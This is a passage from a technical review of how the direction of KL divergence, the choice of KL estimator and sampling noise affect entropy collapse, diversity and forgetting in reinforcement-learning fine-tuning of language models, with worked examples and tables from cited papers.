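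Even so, the policy's expected entropy can fall. A small example shows how. Take two answers with equal probability, a learning rate of 1 and one sample per step. Whichever answer comes up, its probability rises to 0.73, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58. On the next step there are two possibilities:

- With probability 0.73, the model samples the leading answer again. Its probability rises to 0.82 and the entropy falls to 0.47.
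- With probability 0.27, the model samples the other answer. The leader's probability falls to 0.39 and the entropy rises to 0.67.

The average entropy after this step is 0.52, lower than before, although the average change in the logits is exactly zero.

The paper proves the general result by expanding the entropy around the current parameters. The first-order term averages to zero, leaving the curvature term. If entropy is concave along every possible update, random updates lower it on average. The paper calls the repeated effect "variance accumulation", which requires both noise and a target that moves with the policy. If the model instead trains on samples from a frozen copy of itself, the target stays fixed, so later samples can correct earlier errors.

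With two answers, entropy is a concave function of the log-odds, as the theorem requires, only while the more probable answer has a probability below about 82%. Above that, entropy is convex, and small random steps raise its expected value slightly. The theorem therefore explains how a balanced policy starts to narrow, but it does not cover a policy that is already concentrated.

Wang and colleagues avoid this condition by measuring diversity differently. For a policy that already gives all its probability to valid choices, they track the KL divergence from the uniform distribution over those choices to the policy. For a softmax policy, this divergence is a convex function of the logits, so zero-mean noise in the logits can never lower it on average. In the two-answer example, it starts at 0, rises to 0.12 after one step and averages 0.20 after two. The divergence and the expected entropy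 can both rise, because the divergence grows without limit as an answer's probability approaches zero, whereas a very rare answer contributes almost nothing to entropy. The result matches their path-finding experiment, where diversity kept falling after the model reached 100% accuracy.

Reversing the rewards helps to distinguish the noise explanation from the usual one, in which training reinforces common answers because it samples them more often. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective* gave every sampled answer a reward of −1. Under the usual explanation, this should spread the policy out, because training pushes down common answers most often. But the updates still have zero mean and the same variance, so the theorem still predicts that expected entropy will fall wherever its condition holds.

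The two-answer example shows how both can be true. Suppose the leader has probability 0.73 and the reward is reversed. In 73% of cases, the step penalises the leader and the entropy rises from 0.58 to 0.67. In the other 27%, it penalises the rarer answer, the leader's probability rises to 0.92 and the entropy falls to 0.28. The average entropy after the step is 0.56, slightly below where it started. The researchers saw this pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on school mathematics problems, whose entropy declined over the long run with rare but pronounced drops. The runs used a single random seed and nobody checked the concavity condition for the model, so the test supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much it contributes to ordinary training.

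The entropy lost to noise in one step is proportional to the square of the learning rate and inversely proportional to the number of samples. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the total entropy lost to noise, while the drift towards common answers stays about the same. Larger batches also reduce the noise without affecting the drift.

Subtracting a baseline also helps, most of all near the end of training. The self-distillation proof and the theorem of Wang and colleagues both assume a reward of 1 with no baseline, so the updates stay noisy even when every answer is correct. With GRPO's baseline, a group of only correct answers produces no update. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective* compared reinforcement learning runs that differed only in whether they used such a baseline, and found that entropy fell less in the runs with one, while the final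 reward was similar.

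## The view that a concentrated policy is often the right result

Concentrating on one of several equally good actions does not reduce expected reward. Defenders of mode-seeking also claim that lowering reverse KL always improves a policy, while lowering forward KL can make it worse. They add that mode-seeking training damages a model's existing abilities less.

### A fall in reverse KL improves the policy

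Many algorithms alternate between estimating the action values of the current policy and moving the policy towards the Boltzmann distribution over those values. The values change with the policy, so the target changes after every round. Chan and colleagues ask when moving towards the target produces a better policy. They score a policy by its entropy-regularised return, which adds β times the policy's entropy to the reward at every time step and discounts each successive time step by another factor of γ.

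Let T be the target computed from the old policy's action values, including future entropy bonuses. Then

return(new) − return(old) = β/(1 − γ) × average of [ KL(old‖T) − KL(new‖T) ].

The return rises exactly when the reverse KL to the current target falls on average over the states that the new policy visits, with early visits counting more. The divergence may rise in some states if it falls enough in others, but the earlier proof behind Soft Actor-Critic covered only updates that do not raise it in any state.

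For a single decision with no later consequences, this is the identity between penalised reward and reverse KL. The theorem extends it to problems where a new policy also changes which states occur and the value of each action.

Before an update, however, an algorithm only has data from the states that the old policy visited. Chan and colleagues show that one can average over those states instead if KL(new‖old) is at most some small δ in every state. This requires subtracting 4√2·V·√δ from β times the average fall in reverse KL, where V is a bound on the return. With V = 10 and δ = 0.0001, the subtracted term is already 0.57, so the result is more useful as a reason to take small steps than as a way to certify any particular step. Errors in the estimated action values can also cancel the gain. Even steady improvement may not lead to the best policy, because the gains can shrink to zero early,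 as they do for a Gaussian policy on the worse of two peaks.

### Forward KL can fall while the policy gets worse

Chan and colleagues prove that forward KL has no such guarantee. Their counterexample has one state and two actions, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of −1. Both lead back to the same state. With β = 1, the target takes the good action 88% of the time:

| Policy | Probability of the good action | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Average reward | Reward plus entropy bonus |
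|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| Target | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 1.13 |

The old policy has a high forward KL because it almost never takes the bad action, which the target takes 12% of the time. The new policy corrects this and has a lower forward KL, but it takes the bad action more often than the good one. With γ = 0.9, the return falls from 10.0 to 4.7. Chan and colleagues extend the construction to a chain of states, where forward KL and value both fall at every state.

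The counterexample requires a large jump. Small, exact steps on forward KL would move the old policy from 0.9999 towards 0.88 and stop there, lowering both divergences. In the theorem, "better" means a higher regularised return. As the last row of the table shows, moving from the old policy to the target raises that return but cuts the average reward from 1.00 to 0.76.

The problem is more serious when the policy family is restricted, because even careful descent on forward KL can then make the policy worse. In the earlier Gaussian example, moving from the better peak to the moment-matched fit lowers forward KL but reduces the regularised return by 1.59β.

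Chan and colleagues prove that the policy improves if forward KL falls far enough. When they tested this condition on problems with five actions, it often required almost the largest fall possible. In their experiments, though, reducing forward KL often improved the policy without this guarantee.

### The average of two good actions

Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle. Steering 10 degrees left or right is safe, but steering within 6 degrees of straight ahead leads to a crash. The target distribution is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −10 and 10 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

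A Gaussian policy fitted by forward KL has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.2. Its most probable action is to drive straight into the obstacle, and it crashes 44% of the time. A policy concentrated on the left-hand peak crashes 2.3% of the time, about as often as the target, and never passing on the right doesn't make it perform any worse. This is a reason to prefer reverse KL only when the policy can't represent both options.

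Even then, a policy fitted with reverse KL can settle between the peaks. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, regard this as a failure and correct it by multiplying the entropy term in the KL penalty by a number c below 1. For a language model, this changes the target to one proportional to ref(a)^(1/c) · exp(R(a)/(cβ)), which is sharper than the usual target.

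Omura and colleagues consider a sharper policy a benefit because people often sample from language models at a temperature below 1, which already sharpens the distribution after training. They tested the change in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of fresh samples. A multiplier of 0.9 raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 26.4 to 28.8 on school mathematics and from 59.6 to 60.9 on following instructions. The mathematics scores varied by about two points between runs, so the gain in mathematics could be noise. With a multiplier of 0.8, the model did slightly worse than ordinary DPO at writing code.

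### Learning a new task without losing old ones

The second claim concerns forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a model trains on something new. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that language models forget less with mode-seeking training than with mean-seeking training, even though mode-seeking training can abandon an old mode for a new one. The paper uses a simulation to explain this result.

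The simulation's ideal policy has an "old" peak at −3 with 75% of the probability, representing existing knowledge, and a "new" peak at 3.5 with the other 25%. Chen and colleagues measured the policy's overlap with each peak on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained until the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. A policy with one peak, starting on the old one, lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had a second peak, which started at 0.5, it lost less of the old overlap under reverse KL than under forward KL. It lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact.

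This comparison changes the source of the samples as well as the direction of the divergence. The forward-KL runs drew samples only from the new peak, so nothing in their data rewarded the policy for keeping the old one. Reverse KL used the policy's own samples, most of which came from the old peak. If the target had not included that peak, those samples would have been penalised heavily and the peak could not have survived. If the forward-KL samples had come from both peaks, the two-peaked policy could have matched the whole target and kept its old knowledge. Reverse KL also began to forget when the spare peak started further from the new task.

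Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on language models. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of given answers, and they used only correct answers from a larger model. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown number game. The drop in the table is the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the other tasks plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

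| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

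GRPO caused less forgetting than supervised training in every case. Removing its KL penalty changed little, except in Llama models trained on instructions. Plain REINFORCE also caused much less forgetting. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the reduction to on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current policy.

Their other experiments suggest that the direction of the divergence matters less than how recent the samples are. Rejection sampling fine-tuning on the starting model's answers fits the filtered reference by forward KL. After knowledge training with this method, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 34.6 points lower on other tasks, compared with 0.3 points lower with GRPO. But supervised training caused little or no forgetting when the current model generated new answers at the start of each epoch. Each epoch was still a forward-KL fit, using correct answers from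 a more recent policy.

### Distance from the starting model as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that how much a model forgets depends on how far training moves it on the new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can in simulation. For each task, they did dozens of runs with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. They then measured forgetting by testing the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

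To look for the cause of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying the clothing. KL(start‖trained), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. KL(trained‖start) explained 93%, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL(start‖trained) explained 71%.

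They also calculated which correct labels would move the small network least from its starting distribution. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting, and that it reduces forgetting because the network ends up close to where it started.

Shenfeld and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this closeness. With rewards of 1 and 0, a policy-gradient step is also a forward-KL step towards the current policy's distribution over correct answers. If each round of training fits that distribution exactly, and the policy family has a suitable form, the process converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL(trained‖start). For an unrestricted policy, this is the filtered reference. Ordinary gradient steps don't fit the distribution exactly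 and can move the policy further from its start than necessary. The three-action policy that started at (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) and ended with odds of 18 between its good actions has a KL of 1.01 from its start, compared with 0.69 for the filtered reference. A policy can therefore stay close enough to its start to keep its other skills and still lose variety on the task it is trained on.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their own models, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL(start‖trained) and forgetting. On Countdown, for example, supervised training on a larger model's answers moved the small Llama model much further than training on its own answers did (a KL of 1,255 against 797), but caused slightly less forgetting.

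### Two opposite claims about forgetting

*The Choice of Divergence* argues that reverse KL speeds up forgetting and that forward KL prevents it. This appears to contradict Chen and colleagues, but the two papers compare the policy with different distributions:

| | Chen and colleagues | *The Choice of Divergence* |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution compared with the policy | The ideal policy for the new task | The starting policy |
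| Source of samples for forward KL | New-task answers from another model, or from the starting model | The starting policy's correct answers to problems it had nearly mastered |
| Measure of forgetting | Accuracy on other tasks | Success within several attempts, and the share of solved problems that the model can still solve |

The claims about forward KL are compatible, because using it to fit new answers can overwrite old behaviour that is missing from the data, while using it to fit old answers rehearses that behaviour. In both papers, the models that forget less train on samples close to what they already produce.

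How forgetting is measured explains more of the disagreement. *The Choice of Divergence* trained a Llama model to write database queries and tested it on a different query benchmark. GRPO raised accuracy on a single attempt from 71.0% to 73.0%, but pass@16 fell from 93.2% to 80.6%. Single-attempt accuracy therefore shows no forgetting, even though the model lost the ability to solve about one problem in eight within 16 attempts. The near-zero drops that Chen and colleagues report could hide losses of this kind.

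Papers still disagree about how the penalty KL(π‖ref) affects forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that it usually made little difference, while *The Choice of Divergence* says it makes forgetting worse, though that paper's results are mixed. After the query training, average success within several attempts on mathematics fell from 60.4% to 52.4% without the penalty and to 48.5% with it. But on the query benchmark that matched the training data, pass@16 was higher with the penalty (71.8%) than without it (67.7%), and on the second query benchmark it was 80.6% either way. Rehearsal by forward KL kept the mathematics average at 61.0%, so the evidence that rehearsal helps is much stronger than the evidence that the reverse-KL penalty does harm.

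### When concentration is harmless and when it is costly

Concentration is harmless when the user needs one answer and the reward ranks answers correctly. A model that always solves an equation with the same valid method is as useful to that user as one that varies its methods.

This changes when the user can try several answers and check them. Suppose two methods each solve a different half of the problems, and the policy can't predict which one will work. Always using the same method solves 50% of problems, however many attempts the user allows. Choosing a method at random on each attempt also solves 50% on the first attempt, but 94% within four.

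Concentration is also a disadvantage if the policy has more to learn, because it gets little information about actions it rarely takes. The car that always passes on the left has no practice passing on the right when roadworks close the left side.

Collapse is even riskier when the reward is mistaken. Suppose the reference makes ten answers equally likely, nine right and one wrong, and a checker accepts all ten. A policy that spreads evenly over them is wrong 10% of the time, whereas one that collapses onto a single answer at random has a 10% chance of picking the wrong one and then being wrong every time. Repeated sampling gives no warning of this because the samples all agree. If the reward is slightly higher for the wrong answer, at 1.1 compared with 1.0 for the others, the choice is no longer random. At β = 0.04, the target gives the wrong answer a probability of 58%, and a smaller β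 raises it further.

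## Which divergence, and to which target, training reduces

The rival explanations of collapse start from different descriptions of training. GX-Chen and colleagues, like most of the literature, describe it as reducing a reverse KL. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* lists ordinary reinforcement learning as an approximation to a forward-KL fit. Both descriptions are correct because they refer to different targets. The reverse KL is measured to a target fixed before training by the reward, the reference policy and β, while the forward KL is measured to one that changes with the policy.

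### Forward KL to the policy's own correct answers

Take a prompt whose answers earn 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and let ρ be the policy's current success rate. The moving target, π⁺, is the current policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled, so it gives each correct answer a probability of π(a)/ρ. The forward KL to it is

KL(π⁺‖π) = Σ π⁺(a) log [ π⁺(a) / π(a) ] = Σ π⁺(a) log(1/ρ) = −log ρ,

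with the sums over correct answers. The ratio inside the logarithm is 1/ρ for every correct answer, so averaging changes nothing. For example, a policy of (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) whose first two answers are correct has a moving target of (0.6, 0.4, 0). Both correct answers are twice as probable under the target, and the divergence is log 2, or 0.69.

Reducing this divergence therefore means raising log ρ. That is the objective of MaxRL, the method that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises ρ itself. The two are related by the series

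log ρ = −(1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ)²/2 − (1 − ρ)³/3 − …

Keeping only the first term of the Taylor series of log ρ around ρ = 1 leaves ρ − 1, the expected reward minus a constant. The approximation is close when the policy nearly always succeeds and poor when it rarely does. At a success rate of 0.99, log ρ is −0.01005 and the first term is −0.01. At 0.01, they are −4.61 and −0.99.

In each term, (1 − ρ)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. The gradient of log ρ is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on, while ordinary training uses only the pass@1 gradient.

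For a single prompt, the gradient of log ρ is the gradient of ρ divided by ρ. The two point in the same direction, so the choice between them only affects how much weight each prompt gets. MaxRL estimates its gradient from N sampled answers by averaging ∇log π over the correct ones, and skips the prompt if there are none. *RL2ML* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased for the series cut off after N terms, which limits the weight of any prompt to N. GRPO has an implicit weighting of its own. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that, with large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes the average update the gradient of 2 arcsin √ρ, so a prompt's weight is 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)):

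| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | log ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

These weights do not preserve variety among a prompt's correct answers, because rescaling the gradient does not change how far the odds between two of them drift as accuracy rises. MaxRL could still reduce collapse across a whole training set, because it puts much less weight than GRPO on nearly solved prompts, where the odds drift furthest.

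The identity also holds for any reward between known limits if the reward is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and treated as the probability of accepting the answer. The forward KL to the distribution given acceptance, taken over pairs of an answer and an accept-or-reject decision, is then minus the logarithm of the average rescaled reward.

### A target that forgets what the policy forgets

Without a penalty, the same gradient step can be described as reducing either the reverse or the forward KL. As β goes to zero, Chan and colleagues' reverse-KL loss tends to the highest reward minus the expected reward, which here is 1 − ρ. The forward KL to the moving target is −log ρ. Both depend only on the success rate ρ, so neither penalises a collapsed policy. Ordinary training can accurately be called a forward-KL fit, but it lacks the mode-covering behaviour that the name suggests.

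The missing protection appears when one freezes the target. Let q be a copy of π⁺ taken at some moment, and let the policy go on training. Then

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π⁺) − log ρ.

The first term measures how far the balance among correct answers has shifted since the copy was made. It starts at zero with zero slope, so the first small step is the same whether the target is frozen or moving. The two cases differ after that. When gradient training takes the policy from (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) to (0.852, 0.142, 0.006), the forward KL to the frozen target (0.6, 0.4, 0) is 0.20, nearly all of it from the first term. The forward KL to the moving target is only 0.006, because that target has shifted along with the policy.

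An ideal update would leave the moving target unchanged, but ordinary gradient steps and accumulated sampling noise both shift it, and no term in the objective moves it back.

### Reversing the penalty does not reverse the fit

A developer who wants a mode-covering fit might replace the usual penalty, KL(π‖ref), with KL(ref‖π). The objective becomes

J(π) = E_π[R] − β KL(ref‖π).

To find its optimum, differentiate with respect to each π(a), subject to the probabilities summing to one. This gives R(a) + β ref(a)/π(a) = Λ, where Λ is the same constant for every answer, and so

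π(a) = β ref(a) / (Λ − R(a)).

Λ has no general closed form. It is the one number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. With the earlier reference of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and β at about 0.31, the condition is

0.7β/(Λ − 1) + 0.3β/Λ = 1,

a quadratic whose larger root is Λ = 1.237. Answer A then gets 0.6 × 0.313/0.237, or 0.79. The table compares the two optima at this β and at a smaller one.

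| β | Optimum with KL(π‖ref) | Optimum with KL(ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.84, 0.02, 0.14 | 0.79, 0.08, 0.13 |
| 0.04 | 0.857, 6 × 10⁻¹², 0.143 | 0.847, 0.012, 0.141 |

A remains six times as probable as C in every case, because answers with equal rewards have the same denominator. The reversed penalty leaves more probability on B, the wrong answer, than the usual penalty does. At small β, wrong answers keep roughly β times their reference probability under the reversed penalty, whereas under the usual penalty their probability shrinks exponentially in 1/β.

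The reversed penalty does reduce collapse when good answers have slightly different rewards. Suppose the reference splits its probability equally between two answers that earn 1 and 0.9. At a β of 0.04, the better answer is 5 times as probable as the other under the reversed penalty and 12 times as probable under the usual one. At a β of 0.001, the odds are 200 to 1 and 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1, respectively. However, a policy with odds of 200 to 1 would still look collapsed in any ordinary sample.

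GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that climbing this objective is not a forward-KL fit to any fixed target. A forward-KL fit to a distribution h follows Σ h(a) ∇log π(a). The gradient of the new objective is

∇J = Σ [ π(a)R(a) + β ref(a) ] ∇log π(a).

The two match only if h(a) is proportional to the bracket, plus or minus a multiple of π(a), which averages to zero. The bracket contains the policy, and no such multiple removes it unless all the rewards are equal. Otherwise, h must change whenever the policy does.

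With rewards of 1 and 0, the bracket is a blend of the reference, with weight β, and the moving target π⁺, with weight ρ. In the example, when the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the blend is (0.778, 0.093, 0.130). At the optimum, the blend has moved to (0.792, 0.076, 0.132) and the policy matches it. With a β of 0.04 and a success rate near 1, the fixed reference makes up only about 4% of the blend, and the rest changes with the policy.

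### Three estimates of the penalty and two places to put them

GRPO's penalty, whose derivative follows the opposite divergence from the intended one, is one of three standard ways to estimate KL(π‖ref) from sampled tokens. With r = ref/π for the sampled token, the estimates are

k1 = −log r, k2 = ½(log r)², k3 = r − 1 − log r.

Averaged over the policy's samples, k1 and k3 both give exactly KL(π‖ref), while k2 is close only when the two distributions are similar. Developers often prefer k3, which GRPO uses, because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than k1.

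A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the policy alters both the value of the estimate on each sample and how often each sample occurs, so the gradient of the average has two parts:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

Differentiating the estimate as a term in the loss gives only the first part, while subtracting it from the reward without differentiating it gives only the second. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works out the loss version for all three estimates.

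A case with one token shows what goes wrong. Let the reference be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and let the policy have drifted to (0.69, 0.30, 0.01), so that C is ten times too rare. The true KL(π‖ref) is 0.073. A penalty should push C's logit up, and the last two columns give the average push:

| Estimate | Value when C is sampled | Average | Push on C, in the reward | Push on C, in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
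| k1 | −2.30 | 0.073 | +0.024β | 0 |
| k2 | 2.65 | 0.033 | −0.026β | +0.024β |
| k3 | 6.70 | 0.073 | −0.066β | +0.090β |

In this example, the correct gradient for KL(π‖ref) has size 0.024β. Using k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss gives this gradient. Using k1 in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. Using k3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(ref‖π), which is almost four times the correct size.

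Putting k3 in the reward lowers the probability of C, the neglected answer, when it should raise it. k3 is positive whenever the policy departs from the reference in either direction, so a sample of C loses reward for being too rare. The resulting gradient is that of KL(π‖ref) minus that of KL(ref‖π), so training lowers KL(π‖ref) while raising KL(ref‖π).

For answers of many tokens, the k3 loss is a forward KL only at the level of individual tokens. It compares the next-token distributions of the reference and the policy after prefixes that the policy has generated. It can therefore restore probability to a neglected token only after prefixes the policy still generates.

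*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that using any KL estimate as a loss also ignores each token's effect on later ones. Suppose both models give an opening word the same probability but differ greatly in the passages that follow it. A token-by-token loss does not penalise the opening word, whereas the gradient of the penalty over whole answers penalises it for all the later differences. Putting the sum of k1 over the answer into the reward has the same effect.

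### What the choices do in practice

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with k1 or k3 in either place and β between 0.05 and 1. They scored each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the prompt. The results follow the algebra closely:

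- With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs with no penalty.
- With k3 in the reward, accuracy fell partly or completely apart at every β.
- With k3 in the loss, the usual GRPO choice, training was stable.
- With k1 in the reward, training was stable and final accuracy was higher than with k3 in the loss.

At a β of 0.05, Qwen models trained with k1 in the reward were more accurate than those trained with k3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the differences were 16% and 4%. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the missing part of its gradient, and Qwen models trained this way also beat those with k3 in the loss alone. Both setups use the same estimator, so the difference in accuracy comes at least partly from the gradient.

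*A Comedy of Estimators* also reports that KL(ref‖π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and that entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. Both results would be expected if k3 in the loss acts as a forward penalty. The better-performing models were thus less random, although the paper does not claim that this explains their accuracy. Higher values of β made the models worse in both configurations.

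k3 in the loss is not always stable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found severe gradient spikes with it, and much steadier training with k2. The likely reason is that this work applies the estimate to whole answers, where r can be astronomically large. If the reference's log-probability for an answer is 20 higher than the policy's, k3 is about 485 million and k2 is 200.

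*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* put the penalty in the reward and all three of its models broke down, which appears to contradict the advice to put it there. The results probably differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a step that *A Comedy of Estimators* left out of its scoring. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, β is 0.001, and k1 adds up to 10 for half the answers and 20 for the rest. The penalised rewards are then 0.99 and 0.98. GRPO normalises these to scores of +1 and −1, which are as large as the scores that separate right answers from wrong ones in an evenly split group. Lowering β would not help, because it cancels in the normalisation.

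The paper's own method, FRPO, normalises the original rewards, then subtracts β times the sum of k1 over the current and later tokens. On a 30-billion-parameter model, FRPO gave a higher pass@16 than either the k3 loss or no penalty on all six mathematics benchmarks. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the k3 loss did better than FRPO on four of the six.

The paper's comparison of the two penalty directions, which favoured KL(π‖ref), used FRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With k3-type estimates, pass@16 was as follows:

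| Benchmark | KL(π‖ref) | KL(ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8 | 75.6 |
| AIME24 | 32.2 | 22.3 |
| AIME25 | 11.8 | 18.9 |
| AMC23 | 79.2 | 70.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6 | 53.1 |
| MinervaMath | 48.0 | 46.4 |

KL(ref‖π) gave the better pass@16 result on only one benchmark, even though pass@16 rewards coverage and this penalty is supposedly mode-covering. The comparison is fragile. Subtracting a baseline from the penalty should mainly affect noise, but it cut the MATH500 score with KL(π‖ref) from 84.8 to 68.3, below the 75.2 obtained with KL(ref‖π) after the same change.

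### Measuring both divergences from the reference

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how the strength of the KL penalty, β, affects each divergence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, until its accuracy on a set of competition problems peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint, with the checkpoint as the reference and β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.

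After 100 further steps, a larger β had drastically reduced KL(π‖ref), but KL(ref‖π) had fallen much more slowly and remained far larger. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline in accuracy on the competition problems. A β of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped the model from improving. Huang and colleagues conclude that the penalty is mode-seeking, meaning that it discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference but allows the policy to lose good solutions that the reference would have found.

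The measurement fits that account, but details of the runs weaken the inference. The main runs used k3 in the loss, and its gradient on average follows that of a token-level KL(ref‖π). This penalty already pushed the policy to cover the reference, yet the covering divergence was still large, so the direction of the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. The source of the samples may matter more, because KL(ref‖π) over whole answers includes routes that only the reference takes, while the penalty acts only on text the policy writes. Runs with k2, whose gradient matches that of KL(π‖ref), also showed the same trends in accuracy.

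The other difficulty is that KL(ref‖π) also rises when the policy stops giving wrong answers. In the three-answer example with the usual penalty and a β of 0.04, the exact optimum has a KL(π‖ref) of 0.36 and a KL(ref‖π) of 7.1, even though A and C keep their original odds. The second value is so much larger only because B, the wrong answer, has almost disappeared. A large KL(ref‖π) is therefore evidence of lost solutions only if one restricts both the reference and the policy to correct answers before computing it.

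## Whether the direction matters when the policy is flexible

The textbook contrast between the two directions comes from policies that can't match their target, such as a single Gaussian fitted to two peaks. A language model can give high probability to many separate answers, so the contrast may not apply to it. GX-Chen and colleagues support this argument with two simulations, in which they fitted a Gaussian and then a categorical distribution to a two-peaked target. A categorical distribution has a separate adjustable probability for each possible value. The Gaussian showed the usual contrast, but the categorical distribution reproduced both peaks within 400 steps under either direction.

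The direction stops mattering before the fit is perfect. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, point out that the two gradients agree to first order when the policy is close to its target. Both divergences are then approximately ½ Σ (π(a) − T(a))² / T(a). For the three-action target of (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), a policy of (0.50, 0.02, 0.48) has a reverse KL and a forward KL of 0.0002. The collapsed policy, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), had a reverse KL of 0.63 and a forward KL of 1.58.

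Reinforcement learning usually starts much further from the target. If the reference answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time and β is 0.04, the reverse KL from the starting policy to the target is 20 and the forward KL is 2.3. So even a policy that can represent the target may take different paths under the two directions.

### Benchmarks with discrete actions

Early experiments found little difference between the directions. Chan and colleagues tested softmax policies on discrete versions of their Switch-Stay problem and their maze, and found that the two directions gave similar results on Switch-Stay and similar exploration in the maze. They also found almost no difference on eight larger discrete-action tasks, five of them simplified Atari games. On most of the benchmarks, discrete and continuous, β and the learning rate mattered more than the direction.

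Chan and colleagues suggest that the direction matters less for a softmax policy because such a policy can represent several peaks. But they also suspect that the action values in these benchmarks mostly have one peak. If so, the null results are weak evidence about collapse, because the policies rarely had equally good actions to drop. The benchmarks also measured reward, which stays the same when a policy drops one of two equally good actions.

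### Diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into an action over many small steps. Unlike a Gaussian, they can represent several peaks in a continuous action space. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared the two KL directions using fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. The target was the usual one for a KL penalty, with the policy that produced the recordings as the reference.

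The forward-KL method trains on the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated values. The reverse-KL method samples actions from the policy being trained and follows the gradient of their estimated values and the penalty. The table gives average normalised scores on nine simulated locomotion tasks:

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (VPSDE) | 80.2 | 87.3 |
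| Diffusion (GVP) | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Flow (I-CFM) | 76.2 | 83.4 |

Reverse KL did better with every model, but its advantage depended on the data. On a hopping robot, it scored 101.1 against forward KL's 74.6 when the recordings came from a mediocre policy, but 107.8 against 112.0 when they included expert behaviour. Zhang and colleagues think reverse KL helps with mediocre data because it moves further from the recorded actions. The two methods also differ in more than the direction of the KL, since only the reverse-KL method starts from a pretrained model and tries actions outside the dataset.

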